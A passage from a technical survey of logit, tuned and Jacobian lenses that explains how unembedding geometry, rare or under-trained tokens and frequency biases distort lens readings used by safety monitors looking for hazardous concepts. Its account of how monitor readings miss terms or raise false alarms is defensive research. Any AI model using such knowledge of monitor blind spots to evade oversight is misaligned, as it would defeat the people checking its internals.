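The errors that the theorem guarantees can therefore all lie among unlikely tokens. The output layer tightly constrains the order of those tokens. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a random matrix with seven tokens and three dimensions can produce only 352 of the 5,040 rankings, and this share shrinks rapidly as the vocabulary grows. A token's position far down a lens's list may reflect these constraints more than anything specific to the state.

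### Tokens that can never rank first

Godey and Artzi's construction chooses the rows freely, but training may arrange them less favourably. Consider a model with two dimensions, four tokens and no bias terms:

$$u_A=(1,0),\quad u_B=(0,1),\quad u_C=(-1,-1),\quad u_R=(0.1,\,0.1).$$

In a state $(x,y)$, the tokens score $x$, $y$, $-(x+y)$ and $0.1(x+y)$. The first three rows are the corners of a triangle, and the row of $R$ lies inside it. It is a weighted average of the corners:

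$$u_R = \tfrac{11}{30}\,u_A + \tfrac{11}{30}\,u_B + \tfrac{8}{30}\,u_C .$$

The score of $R$ is the same weighted average of the other three scores, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. $R$ can at most tie with all the others, which happens when the state is zero. Its score still depends on the state, as the table shows.

| State | Scores of A, B, C | Score of R | Rank of R | Probability of R |
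|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1, 0.1, −0.2 | 0.02 | third | 25.2% |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, −2 | 0.2 | third | 18.0% |
| (5, 5) | 5, 5, −10 | 1.0 | third | 0.9% |
| (−1, −1) | −1, −1, 2 | −0.2 | second | 9.2% |

The first three states point along the row of $R$. As they grow longer, the score of $R$ rises fiftyfold, but its rank stays the same and its probability falls sharply because the scores of $A$ and $B$ rise by more. The last state points in the opposite direction, and $R$ moves up to second place.

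*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved the general result that a token whose row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows can never have the highest probability. The common shift doesn't change this, because it moves all the rows together and leaves an interior row inside the hull. Demeter and colleagues suggested that infrequent words would be particularly affected, because their rows are often short. In their example, a model should be almost certain that "America" follows "the United States of", but it could not be if the row for "America" were interior.

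The search for interior words used small recurrent language models with 50, 100 or 200 dimensions. In the 200-dimensional version of one model, the 500 interior words with the highest peak probabilities averaged a peak probability of 0.113%, compared with 99.0% for the corresponding non-interior words. A trigram model, which predicts from counts of three-word sequences, gave the interior words 12.5%. The effect weakened with size. In a stronger model, the average for interior words rose from 0.4% at 50 dimensions to 40.0% at 200.

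The problem barely affected overall perplexity. When Demeter and colleagues added trigram predictions to the 100-dimensional version of the stronger model, in contexts where an interior word was likely, test perplexity fell from 645.6 to 306.7 on interior words but only from 67.4 to 67.0 over all words. Their method for finding interior words was approximate, and they tuned it separately for each model so that it flagged at least 1,000 words, so the number of flagged words is weak evidence of how common the problem was.

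Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test. A token $t$ can rank first if some state $h$ satisfies

$$(u_i - u_t)\cdot h + (b_i - b_t) < 0 \quad\text{for every other token } i,$$

where $b_i$ is the output bias of token $i$. A linear programme, a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities, can determine whether such a state exists. As this is slow for a whole vocabulary, Grivas and colleagues first tried a quick search that starts from a state equal to the token's own row. If another token wins there, the search reflects the state across the boundary where the two tokens tie, then tries again.

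Of 150 public models examined, 13 had tokens that can never rank first. All 13 were translation models from one group, with 512 dimensions and an output bias, and each had between 1 and 184 such tokens. These tokens were very rare, and most were single characters or garbled fragments. One of the few recognisable pieces of a word was "erecti", which the tokenizer produced mainly from misspellings and rare clinical terms. Bias terms alone do not explain the result, because many of the unaffected models had them too. But Kar showed that training can push the output bias of rare tokens too low, which would make it harder for them to rank first.

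Every token could rank first in all seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, and the quick search needed only about one step per token. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more language models and got the same result. The likely reason is high dimension. Among random points in many dimensions, nearly every point is a corner of the convex hull, even when there are far more points than dimensions. In Grivas and colleagues' simulations with 10,000 random rows, tokens that could not rank first disappeared at about 30 dimensions, and current large models have thousands of dimensions.

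This geometric obstacle is therefore probably not why a rare token does not rank first in a lens's list for a large language model. But the exact test establishes only that a suitable state exists mathematically, and the layers below may never produce it. Grivas and colleagues suspect that this makes some tokens very hard to produce, but leave the question to future work.

### Training signal lost at the output layer

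Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck does more harm during training than it does to the finished model. To correct the earlier layers, the training program has to send the gradient with respect to the logits, $g_v = p_v - y_v$, back through the unembedding, which reduces it to $d$ numbers:

$$U^\top g = \sum_v p_v u_v - u_t .$$

Any part of $g$ that is orthogonal to all the columns of $U$ vanishes in this product. In models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, Godey and Artzi found that the vanishing part had 95% to 99% of the gradient's norm, or length. The surviving part has between 14% and 31% of the original length, rather than 1% to 5%, because the two parts are perpendicular and their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem.

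To see whether losing part of the gradient matters, they trained models with two billion parameters that were identical except for the rank of the output matrix. The model with full rank, 4,096, needed only a sixteenth as much text to match the final loss of the model with rank 32. However, a lower rank also restricts what the output layer can express. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) separated the two effects in a model with 2.26 million parameters. (The LM head is the output layer.) Halving the rank of the whole output layer raised the loss by 0.180, while halving only the rank of the gradient it sends back raised the loss by 0.059. Removing gradient directions that normally get through is therefore harmful, but the experiment does not establish that a model would benefit from receiving the directions that are normally lost.

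Godey and Artzi's other main experiment used an artificial language, SpamLang, in which every sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated 64 times. A model only has to learn to repeat what it has just read, and its output layer can express the solution for any vocabulary size. They trained a 576-dimensional model on 41 million tokens, with vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and at the largest sizes no learning rate they tried worked properly. A sample from the model repeated its first symbol correctly with a vocabulary of 16,384 symbols but was mostly wrong symbols with 131,072.

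This experiment cannot show whether the lost gradient affects rare tokens more than common ones. All symbols in a given version of SpamLang are equally frequent, and as the vocabulary grows, the expected number of occurrences per symbol falls from about 40,000 to about 300. Murugan points out that these occurrences come in blocks of 64, so at the low end the model sees only about 4.9 independent sequences per symbol. Too few examples could explain the failure without any gradient bottleneck. When Murugan instead enlarged the output vocabulary of a tiny byte-level model from 256 to 4,096 entries, adding only entries that never occurred as targets, the loss hardly changed (2.259 and 2.264).

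Godey and Artzi did not break down their measurements on real text by token frequency either. They found that the surviving gradient puts relatively more weight, in the form of noise, on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, but a token that is unlikely in one context can be common overall. They also traced individual predictions in GPT-2. When the correct next token was "1907", the surviving gradient also favoured nearby years and the unrelated fragment "metry". For "May", it favoured "Might" and "Mayhem".

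The formula for $U^\top g$ suggests how rare tokens could be affected more. The correct token affects the signal to earlier layers only through its own row, $u_t$. If the rows of several rare tokens lie close together, as Gao and colleagues' theorem predicts, the earlier layers receive nearly the same correction whichever of those tokens was correct. Neither Godey and Artzi nor Murugan tested this. A rare token's own row loses none of its training signal this way, because its update uses the gradient before the reduction. In another of Murugan's small models, removing the part of the gradient that vanishes in the reduction from the output layer's updates raised the loss from 2.26 to 2.89, so ordinary training does use that part.

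### Rank and score as evidence

A lens uses the same unembedding matrix, so its readings have the same constraints. If a nerve agent's name is a single token and a lens does not list it among its top ten, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Other tokens can push the name off the list, and a model may represent the nerve agent without being in a state that would rank its name first.

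A change in the token's own score is better evidence. One can measure it by comparing the text of interest with similar text that lacks the concept. If the normalised states, after any conversion by the lens, are $\hat h_1$ and $\hat h_2$, the change is

$$\Delta z_v = u_v\cdot(\hat h_1-\hat h_2).$$

The change in a token's score between two states depends only on the token's row and the difference between the states, whereas the change in its rank also depends on every other row. In the two-dimensional example, reversing the state from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) lowers the score of $R$ from 0.2 to −0.2 but improves its rank. The case for using scores is based on this geometry, not on an experiment comparing scores and ranks in a safety monitor.

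A token's raw change in score includes a common shift that is the same for every token. Subtracting the average change over the vocabulary removes this shift. Scores also cannot move independently. A rise for "Mayhem" may only mean that the state has moved towards "May", so it helps to check whether the token's score rose more than those of tokens with similar rows. If training has left the token's row without meaning, neither its score nor its rank is informative.

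## Checking a model's vocabulary before reading from it

Anyone with a model's tokenizer and weights can check, before taking any reading, whether the tokens for a concept are likely to have usable vectors. This matters most for lenses, which use the whole unembedding matrix. The first checks need only the tokenizer, and the last ones involve prompting the model.

### Listing the tokens for a concept

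The first step is to list words for the concept, including abbreviations, common misspellings and translations. Tokenizers distinguish capitals and leading spaces, so each word gives six strings to try: lower case, initial capital and full capitals, each with and without a space in front. The tokenizer encodes some of these strings as single tokens and splits others into several.

The list should also include the pieces of words that the tokenizer splits. For example, the tokenizer of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models splits " pseudocode" into " pseud" and "ocode" (Finke, 2025, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*). Searching a lens's output for "pseudocode" will therefore never find it, but "ocode" might well be there.

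A second test finds unreachable tokens, which ordinary text never produces. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) decode each token into text and encode the text again. If a different token comes back, the original is unreachable. In Cohere's Command R models, they found more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, all clearly untrained. A lens ranks such tokens along with all the others. Land and Bartolo also set aside tokens that hold only part of a character's bytes, which matters for words in non-Latin scripts.

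Variants of a word that differ only in capitals, spaces or punctuation tend to have similar vectors. *Kronecker Embeddings* looked up the nearest neighbours of common words in the embedding matrices of six recent models, after subtracting the mean row. In DeepSeek-V3, the five nearest neighbours of "run" were all such variants, and did not include "runner" or "running". In the word families that gave clean results, about two thirds of the five nearest neighbours were such variants.

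If unembedding rows cluster in the same way, as they do in a tied model, a top-ten list may contain only three or four distinct words in several spellings. If none of the six strings is a single token, the list cannot contain the concept's name, so the name's absence is no evidence about the concept.

### Estimating frequency when the training data are secret

Few developers publish their training text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card describes the data only as trillions of tokens "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". Researchers can count tokens in a public corpus instead, but those counts may overstate how often the model saw the words that a safety monitor looks for, because OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the training text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

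A token's ID number gives a rougher estimate of how common the token is. Byte-pair encoding, the usual method of building a vocabulary, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent pieces into a new token, so common tokens tend to get low numbers. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.725 between GPT-2's ID numbers and token counts from a public imitation of its training data.

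The order of token IDs reflects the text used to train the tokenizer, but the model may have been trained on different text. GPT-2 and GPT-J both have the token " SolidGoldMagikarp", which Land and Bartolo confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J but did not confirm in GPT-2. The order is also unreliable when a developer has extended an older vocabulary, as Meta did for Llama 3 by adding 28,000 tokens.

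The vectors themselves give a closer estimate. In 20 models, regression has found a direction $w$ along which the position of a token's vector follows the logarithm of its count $n_v$:

$$\log n_v \approx a + w\cdot u_v .$$

To find $w$, one computes the principal components of the matrix (the directions in which its rows vary most), keeps those related to log frequency in a public corpus, and combines them. The correlation with log frequency is typically about 0.9, in both embeddings and unembeddings. Eighteen of the models are open models or variants of them, with up to 70 billion parameters. The fit was weakest for the CodeGemma models, probably because they were trained largely on code, and web text is a poor substitute for it.

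The other two were tiny character-level models trained on Shakespeare, so their training text is fully known. One of them had the highest correlation of all, but this is limited confirmation because a few dozen characters are easy to fit. The two rarest characters, which appeared only once or twice in training, were large outliers. The direction is therefore least reliable for the rarest tokens, which are the main concern here.

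Because the fit relies on public counts, it is best to test it on held-out tokens. It can then be useful for checking individual tokens. If a token is common on the web but its vector lies among those of rare tokens, the developer may have filtered out the texts that contained it.

Frequency also affects a list as a whole. In GPT-2 small, adding a large multiple of the frequency direction to the final state changed the model's answer from " Paris" to the rarer " Cologne". Subtracting it produced " London" and then " New". This took much larger multiples than steering with other features usually does, so normal variation along this direction probably has a modest effect. Still, a list full of rare words may partly reflect a shift along it.

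### Measuring the shape of the matrix

A reader of lenses should measure the unembedding rows in the form in which the lens uses them. With the final normalisation's gains $g_j$ included, the row of token $v$ has entries $g_j u_{vj}$. The useful quantities are the length of each row, the mean row $\bar u$ and the average cosine similarity between rows. The last of these needs no loop over billions of pairs, because it is almost exactly

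$$\bar c \approx \left\lVert \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \frac{u_v}{\lVert u_v\rVert}\right\rVert^2 ,$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The only error comes from pairing each row with itself, which adds at most $1/V$.

One then subtracts $\bar u$ from every row and computes the average again. The centred rows sum to zero by construction, so the new value will be close to zero in almost any model and confirms only that the common shift is gone. The average among the rare tokens alone is more informative. If it stays high after centring, the scores of different rare tokens rise and fall together, and a lens that lists one of them has hardly distinguished it from the others.

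The length of the mean row is easy to misread. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model in its comparison. That figure is the ratio of GPT-OSS-120B's mean-row length, 21.99, to Llama-3.2-1B's, 0.35. It leaves out SmolLM2-135M, whose mean row has a length of 2.18. The table gives the average cosines from the same comparison, before centring, with their square roots in the last column. If all of a model's rows were equally long, the square root would be the length of the mean row as a fraction of the length of each row.

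| Model | Length of mean row | Average cosine | Implied shift relative to row length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

By this measure GPT-OSS-120B is unremarkable. Its mean row is long because all its rows are long. Dividing the mean row's length, 21.99, by 0.22 gives a typical row length of about 100, which fits Finke's finding that some GPT-OSS rows are longer than 200. Multiplying a whole matrix by 60 makes the mean row 60 times as long without changing the angles between rows. *Kronecker Embeddings* suggests that tied embeddings, a large vocabulary and long training explain the unusually long mean row, but this is conjecture, and there is little to explain because the model's cosines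 are ordinary.

The comparison also covers only input embeddings. In an untied model, the lens uses a different matrix, which needs its own measurement. Even a large common shift in that matrix is no reason to distrust a top-ten list. Other measures of isotropy have their own weaknesses, and Bernas and colleagues point out that some conclusions in this field depend on brittle measures.

### Finding under-trained tokens

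Some vocabulary entries appear so rarely in training that their vectors carry little meaning. Many are left over from building the tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding builds longer tokens by merging shorter ones and keeps every intermediate piece, so GPT-2 has a token " TheNitrome" left over from building " TheNitromeFan", a username. Others come from text that was used to build the tokenizer but not to train the model.

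Land and Bartolo use a different indicator for each kind of model. In an untied model, they take the length of the token's input embedding. A token that never occurs receives no gradient there, so its embedding either shrinks towards zero under weight decay or stays at its initial value, which is usually small. In a tied model, they start from reference tokens that almost certainly never occurred, such as placeholders for future use or byte values that valid text cannot contain. They average the rows of these tokens into a vector $u_{\text{ref}}$ and compute the cosine distance of every token from it:

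$$d_v = 1 - \frac{u_v\cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_v\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{ref}}\rVert}.$$

A small distance is suspicious, because training pushes the output rows of all absent tokens in much the same direction.

The indicators only rank candidates, so Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% by prompting. They give the model repetitive text that would make it repeat any normal token with high probability. If the candidate's probability stays below 1% in every version of the prompt, they count the token as under-trained.

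This test typically confirmed 5–50% of the candidates, or 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. In Llama 3 8B, it confirmed 556 tokens out of 128,256. Two models fell outside the typical share of the vocabulary. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same data, was below it with 10 confirmed tokens out of about 50,000, and Qwen1.5 32B was above it with 2,450, or 1.6%.

The best evidence for the method comes from OLMo v1.7, an open model whose token counts from training are available. All the indicators correlated strongly with those counts, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. Land and Bartolo's prompting test confirmed 191 tokens when they ran it on the whole vocabulary and 175 when they ran it on only the top 2% of candidates.

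The input indicator depends on how the developer applied weight decay, which is often undocumented. It did not work for the first version of OLMo, which was trained without weight decay, so Land and Bartolo used the output rows instead. In untied models, the output indicator is worth computing anyway for someone using a lens, because it measures the rows that the lens uses. The two indicators can differ for the same token. For example, a marker for the start of a text occurs in every input but is never a target, so it may have a good embedding and a useless unembedding row.

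*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) finds many more faulty tokens than earlier work, mainly because it defines them more broadly. It asked ten models, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and GLM-4.7, to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens failed at least one task. Repetition alone accounted for 6.8% to 9.6%. The paper also cites user reports of such tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

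These percentages reflect more than under-training. Llama 3.1 has the same vocabulary in both sizes tested, yet 17.2% of tokens failed in the 8-billion-parameter model and 12.4% in the 70-billion one. A more capable model evidently handles the same tokens better. The repetition task also accepts any output that matches the string exactly, so a model can pass by spelling the string out in smaller tokens even if the token's own unembedding row is useless. Land and Bartolo's test measures the probability of the token itself, so it is the better guide for a lens.

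Tang and colleagues then replaced each faulty token in the input with an equivalent sequence of other tokens, chosen case by case. On average, 85% of the faulty tokens passed all three tasks after this change. In their example, a model misidentified "fortawesome", an icon library, as a game about building forts, but identified it correctly when the same letters were split into different tokens. So a model may have learned a concept well but fail to recognise one token for it. If a monitor misses a term in the input, splitting the term differently and repeating the reading is worth trying.

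Strange tokens are not always under-trained. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) analysed the unembedding matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B without running the model and found clusters of ethically troubling vocabulary along some of the matrix's strongest directions. This suggests the words were over-represented in training. A model can also capture some of a token's meaning even when it can't reproduce the token. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

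If a token fails the prompting test, its absence from a top-ten list is uninformative, and its presence there is hardly better evidence. Passing doesn't show that the token's row responds to the concept when the word is nowhere in the text, because the prompts ask for repetition, which a model can manage by copying.

### Are the vectors of rare tokens long or short?

The length of a token's unembedding row affects where a lens ranks it, but the literature seems to disagree about which tokens have long rows. Earlier work cited by Bernas and colleagues found longer vectors for rare tokens. One proposed explanation for the many English words in J-lens readings depends on the opposite assumption, that more likely tokens have somewhat longer rows, but no measurement supports it.

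Much of the conflict disappears once the measurements are sorted by matrix.

| Matrix | How length varies with frequency |
|---|---|
| OLMo-1B untied, input (Lopardo and colleagues) | Nearly flat, between about 0.8 and 1.0 |
| OLMo-1B untied, output, and OLMo-1B tied (Lopardo and colleagues) | Rises up to about 10,000 occurrences, then falls |
| GPT-2, tied (Yamagiwa and colleagues) | Many of the longest rows belong to rare and under-trained tokens |
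| GPT-OSS, input (Finke) | Shortest for tokens never seen; very long for some rare tokens and some common ones |

In the output matrix of OLMo-1B, both claims are right over part of the frequency range, because length increases with frequency among the rarer tokens and decreases among the most frequent ones. *STRATA* (2020) found the same pattern in the token embeddings of models for Java and Python code. A study that compares mid-frequency words with very common ones will therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that compares them with rare words. The OLMo measurements come from early in training, after 20 billion tokens, when the untied input matrix had hardly changed from its starting values, so later checkpoints could look different.

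GPT-2 plausibly has long rows for rare tokens because a long row can keep the score of a token that never occurs low, as Gao and colleagues argue. A short row can do the same when combined with a strongly negative constant, which the bias of the final LayerNorm supplies. GPT-2's rarest tokens include both kinds of row. The choice of optimizer can also reverse the pattern of long rows for rare tokens, as it did for Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk.

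A very short input embedding is a good sign that a token never occurred in training, but a long one doesn't show that the token is common. Finke found about 936 GPT-OSS tokens whose embeddings had a length near 2, mostly reserved entries and unused bytes. Some tokens from Abkhaz and from Chinese gambling and adult websites had lengths around 200, not far below the 247 of " accordingly". GPT-5 could translate several of the Chinese tokens, so they had occurred in its training. Finke's interpretation assumes that weight decay acted on the input embeddings and that they are not tied to the output embeddings.

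The lengths of input embeddings have little direct effect on what the model does next. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found that rarer tokens had embeddings with higher variance across their entries (a rank correlation of −0.63 with token count), but applying LayerNorm directly to the embeddings made their lengths equal. Output rows are not normalized in this way, so differences in their lengths directly affect the scores.

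No general rule about rare tokens can therefore replace measuring the rows in question. Each row's length should be measured from the mean row, since a shift common to all rows does not affect the ranking. If the centred row for a toxin's name is half as long as those of its competitors, it needs a cosine of 0.4 with the state to reach the score they reach with 0.2. The name can then miss the top ten even when its row has a higher cosine with the state than any of theirs.

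## Reading a concept with a lens and correcting for frequency

Every lens scores a token using that token's unembedding row, so the row's length and the shift it shares with other rows affect every reading. Lenses also differ in how they convert the state, and this affects which tokens they favour.

### Three ways to convert a state

The logit lens makes no conversion. It normalises the intermediate state $h_\ell$ and multiplies it by the unembedding as if no layers remained:

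$$s_v^{\text{logit}} = u_v\cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

The tuned lens comes from Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. It first applies a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$:

$$s_v^{\text{tuned}} = u_v\cdot \mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ separately for each layer until the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible.

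The Jacobian lens replaces the remaining layers with their average linear effect:

$$s_v^{J} = u_v\cdot \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell),\qquad J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The matrix in brackets is a Jacobian, which measures how much the final state at position $t'$ changes per small change in the intermediate state at position $t$. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues average it over all pairs of positions with $t'\ge t$ in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens.

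They also compared the three lenses on prompts where Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to work out an unstated intermediate word. In one question, the model had to get from the planet Mars to the answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the first 58% of the network. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network and mostly didn't show the steps leading to it.

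Because of how it is trained, the tuned lens is the best of the three at predicting the model's output from an early layer, so it suits someone who wants to know what the model is about to say. The J-lens is the worst at this, but it recovered the intermediate word most often on all six kinds of prompt. On questions that take several steps, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word also changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. The logit lens needs no preparation, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it captures much of the same content in later layers. All the intermediate words in this comparison were single tokens, so it shows little about how well the lenses recover a rare term or one split into several tokens.

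Training a tuned lens takes a lot of memory in large models, because the number of entries in $A_\ell$ is the square of the state's dimension. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) put a full set of lenses for Llama-3-405B, six per layer, at more than 200 billion parameters. One way they save memory is to compare the lens's predictions with the model's only on the tokens to which the model gives the highest probability, for example the top 256. This doesn't train the lens to rank the other tokens, which will usually include a rare word for a dangerous concept. They also offer a version that adds a random sample of the remaining tokens, which keeps the training signal correct on average.

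Even with the full vocabulary, training only loosely determines the lower ranks. On GPT-2 Small, Pettyjohn and colleagues trained two tuned lenses with the same number of matrix parameters but different internal structures. The lenses matched the model's output equally well, but averaged over layers, they agreed on the top token only 79% of the time, and the rank correlation between their lists was 0.57, where 1 would mean identical order. A rare token's exact position far down the list may therefore depend on the lens's internal structure.

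The J-lens avoids fitting to output probabilities, but researchers disagree about what its average captures. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, proved that if the states are Gaussian, $J_\ell$ is the slope of the best linear prediction of the average final state at the current and later positions. In Qwen3-8B, this approximation's error was largest in early layers. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real states are far from Gaussian because a few of their entries take extreme values. On their account, the average keeps directions whose effect on the final state is large and similar across positions and contexts. Effects that vary between contexts tend to cancel.

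This could matter for rare concepts. The 1,000 prompts contain 128,000 tokens, so a word that occurs once in a million tokens probably won't appear in them. The J-lens can still list the word, because the word's row comes from the unembedding. But if the model processes the concept in a way specific to the few contexts where it appears, the average may not capture that. None of these three papers tests whether this happens.

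### What a common shift changes

Write each row as $u_v = \bar u + r_v$, where $\bar u$ is the mean row and $r_v$ is the token's centred row. With $x$ for the converted and normalised state, the score is

$$u_v\cdot x = \bar u\cdot x + r_v\cdot x .$$

The first term is the same for every token, so it doesn't change their ranking. But a shift shared by every token can change the results of two other methods that Gurnee and colleagues use: measuring the cosine similarity between a state and a single token's J-lens vector, and decomposing states into sums of a few such vectors.

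In a two-dimensional example, the state is $x=(1,1)$, a rare token has the centred row $(0,2)$ and a frequent token has the centred row $(1,0.5)$. Adding a common shift of $(3,0)$ to both rows gives $(3,2)$ and $(4,0.5)$.

| Measure | Rows | Rare token | Frequent token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | centred | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Inner product | shifted | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Cosine | centred | 0.71 | 0.95 |
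| Cosine | shifted | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Coefficient in a non-negative sum | centred | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Coefficient in a non-negative sum | shifted | 0.38 | 0 |

The inner product ranks the rare token first, by 0.5, whether or not the rows are centred. The cosine ranks the frequent token first when the rows are centred and the rare token first when they are not, because it divides by the length of each row and centring changes the two lengths by different factors.

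The last two rows of the table show the best approximation of the state as a sum of the two tokens' rows with no negative coefficients. This is a miniature of the decomposition that Gurnee and colleagues apply to J-lens vectors, usually with no more than 25 of them. With centred rows, the sum reproduces the state exactly and uses both tokens, mainly the frequent one. With shifted rows, the frequent token drops out. In general,

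$$\sum_v a_v u_v = \sum_v a_v r_v + \Big(\sum_v a_v\Big)\,\bar u ,$$

so each token added to the sum also adds some of the shift. If the state does not contain that much of the shift, the decomposition has to use smaller coefficients or different tokens.

The shift cannot affect the model's output probabilities, so a measure that changes with it partly reflects something irrelevant to the output. Centring the rows removes the shift. For the J-lens, the vectors to centre are $J_\ell^\top u_v$, which all share the shift $J_\ell^\top\bar u$. Even after centring, the cosine can disagree with the inner product. In the example, the model would give the rare token the higher probability because its row is longer. The cosine ignores this length, which is useful only if one believes the length has nothing to do with the concept.

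The shift also affects a monitor that sets a threshold on one token's raw score. In the example, changing the state from $(1,1)$ to $(2,1)$ leaves the rare token's centred score at 2 but raises its raw score from 5 to 8. A monitor with a threshold of 6 would therefore raise an alarm even though nothing specific to the token has changed.

### Long rows can crowd a list

Suppose a state has nothing to do with any of the tokens in a vocabulary. Their centred scores will still vary by chance, and tokens with longer rows will vary more. The typical size of this variation, or spread, is the standard deviation

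$$\sigma_v = \sqrt{r_v^\top \Sigma\, r_v},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the states. If the states vary equally in all directions, $\sigma_v$ is proportional to the length of $r_v$.

Suppose 100,000 tokens have scores with a spread of 1 and 1,000 tokens have scores with a spread of 1.5, all normally distributed around zero. The table shows how many should pass various thresholds by chance.

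| Threshold | Tokens with spread 1 | Tokens with spread 1.5 | Share with spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135 | 23 | 14% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 94% |

At a threshold of 4, about seven tokens pass on average, and more than half of them come from 1% of the vocabulary. The imbalance grows towards the top of the list, which is the part people read. These averages hold even if the tokens' scores are correlated, although correlated tokens will tend to appear together.

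Whether the crowding favours rare or frequent tokens depends on which have the longer rows, and this varies between models. Row length is only a rough guide to spread, because real states vary much more in some directions than in others. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found two dimensions that dominate the covariance from layer 4 onward, so a short row with large entries in those dimensions can have a wide spread.

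The J-lens adds another source of variation. Ostrow and colleagues write a token's J-lens vector as

$$J_\ell^\top u_v = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(a_i\cdot u_v)\,b_i .$$

Here the averaged Jacobian works like a set of separate channels. Channel $i$ responds to the direction $b_i$ in the intermediate state, produces the direction $a_i$ in the final state, and has strength $\sigma_i$. A token's J-lens vector is long if its unembedding row lines up with the output directions $a_i$ of the strong channels. Two tokens with equally long rows can therefore have J-lens vectors of very different lengths, and the difference changes from layer to layer. Measuring the spread of each token's scores on ordinary text, at the layer being read, is safer than inferring it from the unembedding matrix.

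### Default scores

Real states do not average to zero. If $\mu$ is the average of $x$ over ordinary text, a token's centred score splits into two parts:

$$r_v\cdot x = r_v\cdot\mu + r_v\cdot(x-\mu).$$

The first part is the token's default score, which it gets in every context. Only the second part depends on the text.

Default scores can be large for frequent tokens. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* examines eight models on 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. Each model has between 4 and 38 dimensions in its last layer that take extreme values on most inputs. Pythia-12b has 36 such dimensions out of 5,120. When the researchers set all its other dimensions to zero, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the passages.

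In passages where the full model predicted "States", the same 36 dimensions still added about 5 to the logit of "the", roughly as much as they typically add to a frequent token that the model does predict. Adding 5 to a token's logit makes it about 150 times as probable, and the remaining dimensions had to outweigh this increase.

In five of the eight models, these dimensions favour frequent tokens. In OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, they contribute almost nothing to the scores of the tokens they appear to favour, and in Stable-12b they favour no particular token. One therefore has to check for this default in each model.

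The J-lens has no offset that could adjust these defaults. Yan and colleagues show that the best linear prediction of the final state needs one. If $\mu_\ell$ is the average state at layer $\ell$ and $\mu_y$ is the average of the final states being predicted, the offset is

$$\mu_y - J_\ell\,\mu_\ell ,$$

taking the averaged Jacobian as the slope. Leaving it out gives each token a constant error before normalisation. This error does not depend on the text, so it can make the same words appear near the top of many unrelated readings.

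### Which tokens the lenses favour

To measure the bias of a lens, Belrose and colleagues average its probabilities over a large sample of text. Let $q_\ell(v)$ be the average probability that the lens gives token $v$ at layer $\ell$, and $p(v)$ the average probability that the model finally gives it. The bias is

$$D = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)} ,$$

which is zero if the averages agree for every token. For the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the bias of Pythia 160M's final output relative to that of the much larger Pythia 12B was only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens.

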